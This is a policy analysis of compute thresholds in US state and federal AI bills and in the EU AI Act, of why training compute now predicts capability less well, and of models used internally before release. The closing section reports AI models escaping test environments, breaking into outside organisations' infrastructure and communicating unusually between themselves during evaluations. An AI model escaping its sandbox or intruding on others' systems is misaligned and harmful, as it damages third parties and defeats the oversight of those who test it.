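CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the later US thresholds back to the order. California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first state bill to use the same number. Its requirements were much heavier than the order's. A developer would have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and yearly audits, and the state's Attorney General could have sued over serious harm.

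SB 1047 added a cost condition, covering a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. As computing got cheaper, this condition could raise the effective compute threshold. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip at the time, manages about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a large run, so reaching 10^26 would take roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $140 million, and almost any model that met the first condition would also meet the second. At $1 an hour, the same run would cost $70 million, and the bill would cover only models trained with more than about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

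The bill also covered people who modified someone else's covered model, if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. That compute threshold was slightly less than a third of 10^26, close to the one-third rule that the European Commission adopted a year later, but it didn't increase with the original model's compute. A state agency could have changed the bill's compute thresholds from 2027.

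Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. Considering these factors would be close to the EU's original idea of sorting systems by use.

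Newsom was right that compute is a poor guide to what a specialised model can do, and the executive order had allowed for this by setting a separate threshold for biology. But that is a reason to add a second trigger, which his message didn't propose. It is a weaker reason to leave the largest models uncovered, because the case for watching them is that nobody knows beforehand what they will be able to do. The developer of a protein model at least knows its subject, so a legislature could regulate such models on that basis.

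In June 2025, a group of experts that Newsom had convened after the veto wrote that training compute was a reasonable first filter if lawmakers combined it with other measures.

### What the states enacted

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. The main change was in developers' duties. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a general shift after SB 1047, in which bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish documents about their models and safety practices and to report serious incidents.

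SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The law has no cost condition, but it puts heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to report critical incidents and publish some information when it releases the model.

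Lawmakers narrowed the bill considerably as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the concessions to opponents, including raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropping independent audits and leaving out foundation models below the compute threshold. Lawmakers also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer, so a state department can now only recommend that the legislature change it.

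SB 53 doesn't deal with the objection in Newsom's veto message, because it too leaves out small specialised models. SB 1047 would have covered any AI model that was large and expensive enough, but SB 53 covers only foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on proteins is therefore not covered, however much compute it uses. SB 53 also doesn't replace the earlier threshold of 10^23 operations for biology, even though help with making biological weapons is among the catastrophic risks it is meant to address.

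New York's legislature had passed its own version, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. As passed, the bill paired 10^26 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million, as SB 1047 had. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, a sensible addition that closed a gap the EU's threshold leaves open. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments brought its definitions largely into line with California's, including the $500 million revenue figure. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

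Illinois has since enacted a third law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Whose computation counts

State laws explain in one sentence which compute a developer must count, while the European Commission's guidelines take several pages. Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its better answers) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. As in the EU, a developer can't reset the count by renaming an update. If a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then spends 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model.

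However, the sentence doesn't mention the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, which the Commission counts if the data stay private. It also doesn't mention the compute behind a stronger model whose outputs the developer copies.

The wording matters most for companies that build on someone else's model. Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. On a plain reading, the result is a frontier model, because the original run counts towards the total. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The startup has used only about a ten-thousandth of that amount, so its version is a frontier model that has no frontier developer. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act left a similar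 gap, because it allowed a recruitment system to have no provider.

This is the right result for most startups, since they add little to what the model can do. It is harder to justify if the startup has removed the model's safeguards or used 5 × 10^25 operations for further training. SB 1047 would have covered the second case.

### The bills in Congress

The 10^26 threshold returned to federal politics in June 2026 in a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. The draft broadly followed the states' definitions, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer. The states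 use revenue only to decide which frontier developers are large.

The difference could matter for a laboratory that has raised a lot of money but sells nothing. A blog post on the draft, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever's company. With more than $3 billion in funding, it could easily have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and would not have had to tell anyone.

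Obernolte and Trahan corrected this when they introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold and has no revenue condition for the basic category. It adds two tiers, each with revenue and spending tests that a company must meet over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts about five companies in the top tier.

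Safe Superintelligence would now be a frontier developer if it crossed the 10^26 threshold. But a company must pass both tests to be "large", so if it had nothing to sell, it could spend $3 billion without having to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor.

The FRONTIER Act also copies California's sentence on what to count, with two changes. The first is that it replaces "material modifications" with "substantial" ones. Elsewhere the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Releasing weights takes no training compute, so the definition doesn't help much with counting operations. The second change is that the bill drops California's phrase about the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and refers instead to an entity that has trained a frontier model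 "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. The startup that fine-tuned an open-weight model could still reasonably argue that it had not done this, but it would have a stronger argument in California.

| Text | Compute line | Condition about money |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Above 10^26, or above 10^23 for mainly biological data | None |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Above 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 spent modifying a covered model | Training cost above $100 million, or $10 million for a modification |
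| SB 53, 2025 | Above 10^26, including later training | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Above 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Compute cost above $100 million, or $5 million for distillation |
| RAISE Act as amended | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| House draft, June 2026 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million to be covered at all |
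| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Above 10^26, including later training | None for the basic category; revenue and spending tests for two higher tiers |

By early December Congress had three newer proposals to consider. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

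It is unclear whether any of the three proposals keeps the 10^26 threshold. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to "frontier" models throughout without giving a compute figure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares what the bills would let the government do but does not say how each defines the models it covers. Trahan's bill seems the most likely to keep the number, since it revises a bill that had it.

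The definition will matter more in these bills than in the executive order, which required developers above the threshold to report to the government. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would require approval before developers release an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer whose model barely met the definition would therefore have much more to lose than under the order, and more reason to keep the model just below the threshold.

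### The dispute over 10^25

The threshold that caused the most argument in late 2026 was lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and seems to come from a draft federal bill that nobody has introduced. Anthropic had been circulating the draft to congressional offices, and Politico published it in October. The next day, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked it in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

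Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) doesn't name the bill he had in mind, but the figure and the occasion suggest it was Anthropic's draft. Sacks argues that the leading models now take about 10^27 operations, so a threshold of 10^25 is a hundred times too low to identify them. He also argues that compliance costs are largely fixed, so they burden small developers more than large ones and would protect companies like Anthropic from competition.

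The first step is correct and may be understated. Grok-3 was already almost halfway to 10^27 in February 2025, and at Epoch's average growth rate the largest training run would have passed 6 × 10^27 by the end of 2026. A drafter who chooses 10^25 today can't be trying to single out current frontier models.

The second step depends on who trains models of this size. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million in chip time. A well-funded startup can afford that, and newer chips will make it cheaper. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most software companies train nothing on this scale. They pay to use someone else's model or fine-tune an open-weight one, and by mid-2025 Epoch had found only 12 developers with a model above 10^25. Sacks's warning would come true much sooner if the bill counted the original developer's compute against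 every company that fine-tuned the model. If the bill followed California's definition of a frontier developer, it would exclude the large majority of startups. How the bill counts compute may therefore matter more to startups than whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26.

Anthropic's limited reply was about other matters. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft translated the company's existing proposals into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

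There is still a fair case for the lower threshold. Developers that sell their models in the EU already have to track their compute against 10^25, so using the same figure in a US rule would add less work for them than using a new figure. The argument against raising the EU's threshold also applies here. If Congress wants to be told about every model with at least the abilities that worried the White House in 2023, it needs a threshold well below the current frontier.

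The burden on a small company also depends on what it must do once it crosses the threshold. Hashim's criticism of Anthropic's draft was nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He found the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act, because outside evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. A low threshold with light duties might burden a startup less than a high threshold with a licence requirement, once the startup grew large enough to reach the high one. Sacks's complaint would be strongest against a bill that combined a threshold of 10^25 operations with the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, but no published proposal is known to do that.

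### Which models the number catches now

Outsiders disagree about whether any model has reached 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current foundation model meets SB 53's threshold, which would mean the law has no developers to regulate. It puts the threshold several orders of magnitude above the current generation. Both claims were already wrong when California passed the law in September 2025. GPT-4 had come within a factor of five of the threshold two and a half years earlier, and Grok-3 had passed it that February.

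At the end of 2026, the threshold covers roughly as many models as its supporters could want. If the largest training run is about 10^27 operations, the threshold is a tenth of it, which matches the relative threshold that Kumar and Manning tested and is close to what the Commission's outside experts wanted. The match is accidental. It came about because the largest runs grew, and it will not last, because a fixed threshold covers more new models each year. If the largest run is already closer to 6 × 10^27, the threshold is a sixtieth of it.

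Covering too many models is fairly harmless as long as developers only have to publish documents and report incidents, especially since the revenue conditions spare smaller companies most of this work. The FRONTIER Act would also let an official raise the threshold, but not lower it.

Models below the threshold are a more serious problem. A company that trains a general-purpose model in 2026 with 9 × 10^25 operations, using what developers have learned since Grok-3, may well produce a better model than Grok-3. SB 53 places no duties on that company if it has never trained a larger model, yet it requires reports from a company that trained a worse model with 1.1 × 10^26. The same gap applies to models distilled from leading ones, which New York's legislature tried to cover in 2025. Under the assumptions of the October 2023 executive order, no released model was close to being both dangerous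 and small, except possibly in biology, where the drafters set a lower threshold. The laws that copied the 10^26 threshold left out the lower one.

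## Why training compute became a weaker sign of capability

The EU and American thresholds both assume that more training compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous. The link between capability and danger was always loose, because harm also depends on a model's safeguards and on who uses it. The link between compute and capability had much better support when the White House and the EU's negotiators chose their thresholds in 2023. It has weakened since because developers now need less training compute to reach the same capability, train models to reason, spend more compute on each answer, and train small models on the outputs of large ones.

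### What the scaling results showed

A developer can check how well a language model has learned by measuring how well it predicts the next token. The usual measure is the *loss*, also called log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. To calculate it, the developer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in a test text, then averages the results. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69.

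In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls in a regular way as compute, data and parameters increase. Such regularities became known as *scaling laws*. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, take a simple version from a 2022 study of how to divide compute between model size and data:

loss ∝ C^(−0.15)

Here C is training compute. By this rule, 14.4% more compute lowers the loss by 2%, ten times as much lowers it by about 29%, and a hundred times as much halves it. The rule can't hold forever, because some text is unpredictable, so no model can reduce its loss to zero.

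Loss matters to legislators only as a sign of what a model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that it correlates reasonably well with performance on many economically valuable tasks, although models sometimes gained abilities that nobody had predicted from it. This let regulators roughly forecast how capable a model would be from what went into it, and the cost of chips meant that they had only a few companies to watch. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimate that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. A law that counted training operations was therefore counting most of what made a model capable.

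A scaling law describes how a model improves as a developer adds compute while using the same algorithms and the same kind of data. If the developer finds a better algorithm or better data, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model.

### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep getting more performance from the same amount of compute by improving model designs, training settings and data quality. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied this progress in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, using more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a yearly reduction by a factor of about 2.8, or between 1.8 and 5.3 across the interval.

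Other estimates are much higher. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year across several studies. The two ends of that range have very different consequences for a threshold. If a model took 10^25 FLOP to train, this is how much a developer would need to match it later:

| Years later | If the need falls 3-fold a year | If the need falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
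| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The bottom right figure is not believable as a general rule. OpenAI used almost 7,000 times as much compute for GPT-3, and no model trained on so little compute is known to come close to GPT-4. A 60-fold rate might describe some abilities over a short period, but it can't have held for all of them since 2023. Even the slow rate is fast by the standards of legislation. At that rate, a regulator who wanted to keep covering the abilities that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would have needed to cut the threshold to less than a twentieth of that by 2026.

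The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict two standard collections of text, which captures little of the gain from training models to reason. A study that compares the benchmark scores of finished models will include that gain, so its estimate will be higher.

Better training data also made compute a weaker sign of capability. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on various combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or slightly less than 2-fold a year. This is below the bottom of Barnett's range, but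 the experiment was small, with at most a millionth of the compute in the EU's threshold, and it covered only public methods and data, which are probably worse than those leading companies have.

If efficiency gains were the only change, training compute would still be a useful sign of capability. The companies with the most chips can use the better methods too, so in any given year their largest runs should still produce the strongest models. Epoch AI and its coauthors concede that if only pre-training algorithms were improving, policymakers could keep up by updating the thresholds periodically. They are more worried about methods that improve some models far more than others for the same compute.

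### Reasoning training

After pre-training, a developer can give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths and programming exercises, and reward the attempts that succeed. The model learns to work through a problem at length, try different approaches and catch some of its mistakes.

OpenAI's o1 is the best-known early example. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. By the scaling rule above, 10% more pre-training compute would have lowered the loss by only about 1.4%, which would hardly have changed either score.

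The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o or said how much compute it used. o1 also reasons for much longer than GPT-4o before it answers, so some of the gain comes from computation after training. But the difference is large enough that the general point would hold even if the compute estimate were considerably wrong.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example because the company disclosed much more about how it made the model. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, this training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

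Reasoning training helps with some tasks more than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, did not. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained their models for such conditions.

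The EU and California both count reasoning training, but they give each operation in it the same weight as any other. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and then uses a tenth as many for reasoning training. The total is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold, and the model may have improved as much as o1 did over GPT-4o.

This particular problem may shrink as developers use more compute for reasoning training. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they were increasing it about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. That pace can't last long after reasoning training becomes the larger part of the total, because both kinds of training need the same chips. Once developers use as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training, it will add substantially to the count, and models that have had a lot of it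 will be more likely to cross a threshold.

### Compute spent on the answer

No compute threshold in the EU or the US counts inference compute, the computation a finished model uses when it answers or acts. Yet a developer or user can often get better results by using more of it, for example by having the model reason for longer or produce many answers and pick the best.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that scaling up inference compute could break regulation based on training compute. He suggests a rule of thumb that every tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. On that basis, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 10^26.8, because 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8. Its training compute would be a tenth of the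 EU threshold, but its capability would be closer to that of a model well past the American threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos give similar figures:

| Type of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute it can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Maths and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The agreement with Ord is less reassuring than it looks because both estimates draw on the same 2023 analysis, which Villalobos co-wrote. That analysis also predates reasoning models. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure savings of this kind.

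Ord points out that many methods for using more inference compute reach a plateau, after which adding more makes no difference, so running a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the compute might waste most of it. Developers have been raising these plateaus. OpenAI showed that its o3 model could usefully use 10,000 times as much compute on a task as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The gains are still largest on problems where someone can check the answer, or where a person would need to think for a long time.

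Cost also limits how much inference compute is used. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the compute costs $100. No company could offer that to everyone who wants help with an email, but a user with a very important problem might pay it. More inference compute therefore adds little to a model's everyday performance but greatly increases the most it can do, which is mainly what laws on frontier models address.

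Adding inference compute to the count would be a hard way to fix this. Ord observes that the present system regulates dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses of objects. A developer knows how much compute went into training a model and can report it as a single number. Inference compute depends on how much each user chooses to use, and a year after release it may be far greater than anything the developer tried. A threshold that included it would therefore apply to the same model for some customers but not others.

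### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller *student* model learns to imitate a stronger *teacher* from either the teacher's finished answers or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The student learns more from each example when it trains on the probabilities, because they also show the plausible alternatives to each token.

An early example of distillation was DistilBERT, which was trained to imitate Google's language model BERT. It had 40% fewer parameters and kept 97% of BERT's performance, with about 3% of the training compute. Companies now use distillation routinely. Meta, for instance, used a much larger model, Behemoth, to help train its smaller Llama 4 models. Developers do this mainly because small models are cheaper and faster to run, so distillation would be common even if no law used a compute threshold.

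Estimates of how much compute distillation saves vary widely. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that policymakers assume a saving of up to about tenfold, which is a reasonable guess but not a measured constant. They base it partly on examples of students about a tenth of their teacher's size, but a model that small does not necessarily match its teacher. In one set of experiments they cite, the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a saving of only 2.5 times. In another case, the student took 50 times less compute than its teacher.

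The saving also comes partly from not counting the compute used to train the teacher. If the same company trained both models and the teacher is above the threshold, the regulator already knows about the company and probably about the abilities it is passing on. The gap is more serious when the student belongs to another company, which may have no duties under the law, because the teacher's developer has duties but no control over the student. The European Commission's guidelines leave the teacher's training out of the student's total, and California's law does not mention it.

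### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a general-purpose model, V3, in December 2024, and a reasoning model built on it, R1, a month later. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's V3 was trained with a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. If V3 had used all its parameters on every token, the same training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is six times the EU's threshold. Such a model would probably have been better than V3, so the 18-fold reduction in compute probably came with some loss of capability. But the decision to use only some of the parameters on each token was enough to keep V3 below the EU's threshold.

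By Epoch AI's figure, training R1-Zero, an experimental version of the reasoning model R1, took one fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training. That adds about 7 × 10^23 operations and brings the total to roughly 4 × 10^24. R1 itself went through further stages of training, but these are very unlikely to have brought it to the EU's threshold, because they would have had to use another 6 × 10^24 operations, nearly twice as many as V3's whole pre-training run.

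R1 came close to o1 on mathematics problems when o1 was one of the strongest reasoning models available to the public. Article 51's underlying test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so R1 could at least plausibly have counted as a model with systemic risk, even though the compute presumption did not cover it. The European Commission could have designated it, but the duties for general-purpose models only began in August 2025, and by then newer models had overtaken it. The gap in the presumption therefore had no legal effect in R1's case, but it would if a company released a similarly efficient model near the frontier today.

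DeepSeek also fine-tuned several small open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba on R1's answers, which made them much better at mathematics, again with little added compute. This one family of models combines all four developments that made training compute a weaker sign of capability: efficient design, reasoning training, long answers and distillation.

### What OpenAI's pre-training record adds

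Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to separate these causes, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released unusually useful data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use pre-training loss as a common measure of progress and a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on code from the company's private codebase that the models had not trained on.

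Two days later Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

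The period of slow improvement matters at least as much for compute thresholds as the period of rapid improvement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The EU and California enacted their thresholds during these years, when better pre-training had largely stopped being the source of new abilities at the company that had done most to establish the scaling laws.

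That conclusion may be somewhat too strong. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures are adjusted for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the later models would look worse than they are. The test set is also small, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The change of tokens came well before 2026, so it can't easily explain the sudden fall that year.

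The steep part is harder to interpret. In early 2025 Caputo reported growing evidence that pre-training was reaching its limits, possibly because companies were running out of good text. The new figures show that pre-training was still improving OpenAI's models. If OpenAI mainly used larger training runs, the old relationship between compute and capability has partly returned. If it mainly found better methods, a given number of operations now produces more capability than ever, and a fixed threshold is further out of date. OpenAI did not publish the models' training compute, which Raschka writes he would love to see in the same plot.

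In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then in 2026 applied two years of accumulated research at once while also using spare compute. This explanation fits the timing but doesn't separate the effect of the research from that of the additional compute. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz believes that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it.

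Open-weight models give a rough idea of how much improvement comes from outside pre-training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%), so about half of the improvement would have continued without progress in pre-training. Ivanov is not sure that this result applies to the leading closed models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges a related limitation of his own measure, which misses advances made after pre-training. A count of training operations includes some of those advances but greatly understates their importance.

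### Whether compute still works as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the best-known defence of compute thresholds in 2024. They see compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of risk. Such a filter can make a fair number of mistakes and still be useful, as long as it is easy to apply and something else corrects the mistakes.

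Training compute has advantages as a regulatory measure. Developers can estimate it before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and the same unit works for every company. Large training runs are also hard to hide. Barnett puts the hardware for training a frontier model at 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. A regulator can therefore hope to find the training facilities but has little chance of finding every cluster that runs a model.

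The strongest models still tend to come from the companies that use the most compute. Those companies can also use better algorithms, reasoning training and distillation, and can apply them to larger base models. Epoch AI and its co-writers, despite their criticism, expect new capabilities to keep appearing first among the developers that spend the most. Compute remains a good guide for a regulator that only wants to know which few companies to watch this year.

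In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to build policy on, and that many techniques that greatly improve a model's performance "are currently completely ignored by compute thresholds". Ansari, in *Beyond Training* (2026), adds that in Hooker's account more compute does not reliably mean more risk, since much depends on how people use a model. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter has argued that a threshold also rewards developers for staying under it, whether or not this makes their models safer.

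Hooker wrote before o1, and events since then have mostly supported what she said about the techniques. Her argument refutes the claim that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but it is weaker against Heim and Koessler, who don't make that claim. Ansari finds that the literature has been moving towards a middle position, in which thresholds are useful for initial screening but can't be the whole regulatory system.

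The laws differ a great deal in how they treat a capable model that the filter misses. The EU's threshold is close to what Heim and Koessler describe, because the Commission can still designate a model below it. California's SB 53 has no such provision, so a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under that law, whatever it can do. The defence of compute as a first filter therefore doesn't apply to SB 53, which uses compute as the only filter.

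## Laws that apply at release and models kept inside the company

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but drafters also have to decide when a developer's duties begin. The EU followed product law, where most duties begin when a company sells a product or puts it into use. This works if a model can't affect outsiders before its release, but it works less well now that developers use their strongest models in their own research, sometimes for months before release and sometimes with no plan to release them.

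### Why product law starts with the sale

A toaster with faulty wiring can burn down a customer's house only after it leaves the factory. Until then, it mostly endangers the manufacturer's staff, whom workplace safety law protects. Regulating from the point of sale is also convenient because a sale has a date and shows who is responsible.

The AI Act uses two terms from this tradition, which *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines in detail. *Placing on the market* means making an AI system or general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. *Putting into service* means supplying an AI system for its first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union". A bank that builds software to score its own loan applicants therefore has to comply, even if it never sells it.

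However, the Act's article on scope applies the second term only to AI systems, which leaves a gap for general-purpose models:

| What the provider does | AI system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Offers it to others | Covered | Covered |
| Uses it in its own business | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Develops or tests it before either step | Excluded | Excluded |
| Builds and uses it only for scientific research | Excluded | Excluded |

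The exclusions let universities and companies experiment without completing paperwork for every failed prototype. The exclusion for development and testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text of Article 2(8) in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*.

According to Recital 97, the model duties do not apply if a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret an EU law but creates no duties itself. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also exclude companies that use the technology without offering it to the public.

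### What developers do with unreleased models

Keeping a model in-house before release is not new. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. But a model that only answers employees' questions can do little to anyone outside the company, while an agent with access to code, computers and the internet can do much more.

Developers have good reasons to give their models this access. Pistillo's example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google used it to improve its data centres, chip designs and the training of the Gemini models. In August 2026 Anthropic described a more capable model that it called "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it.

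An incident made public in July 2026 contradicted the assumption that harm begins at release. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to its technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic said that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026).

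There may have been earlier warning signs. In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, a commentary for Internet Law Review, Zhang Ying (2026) cites outside experts who found that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communication between models during tests in May and June. The company let training continue. If that account is right, a regulator would have needed to examine the models well before the company decided whether to release them.

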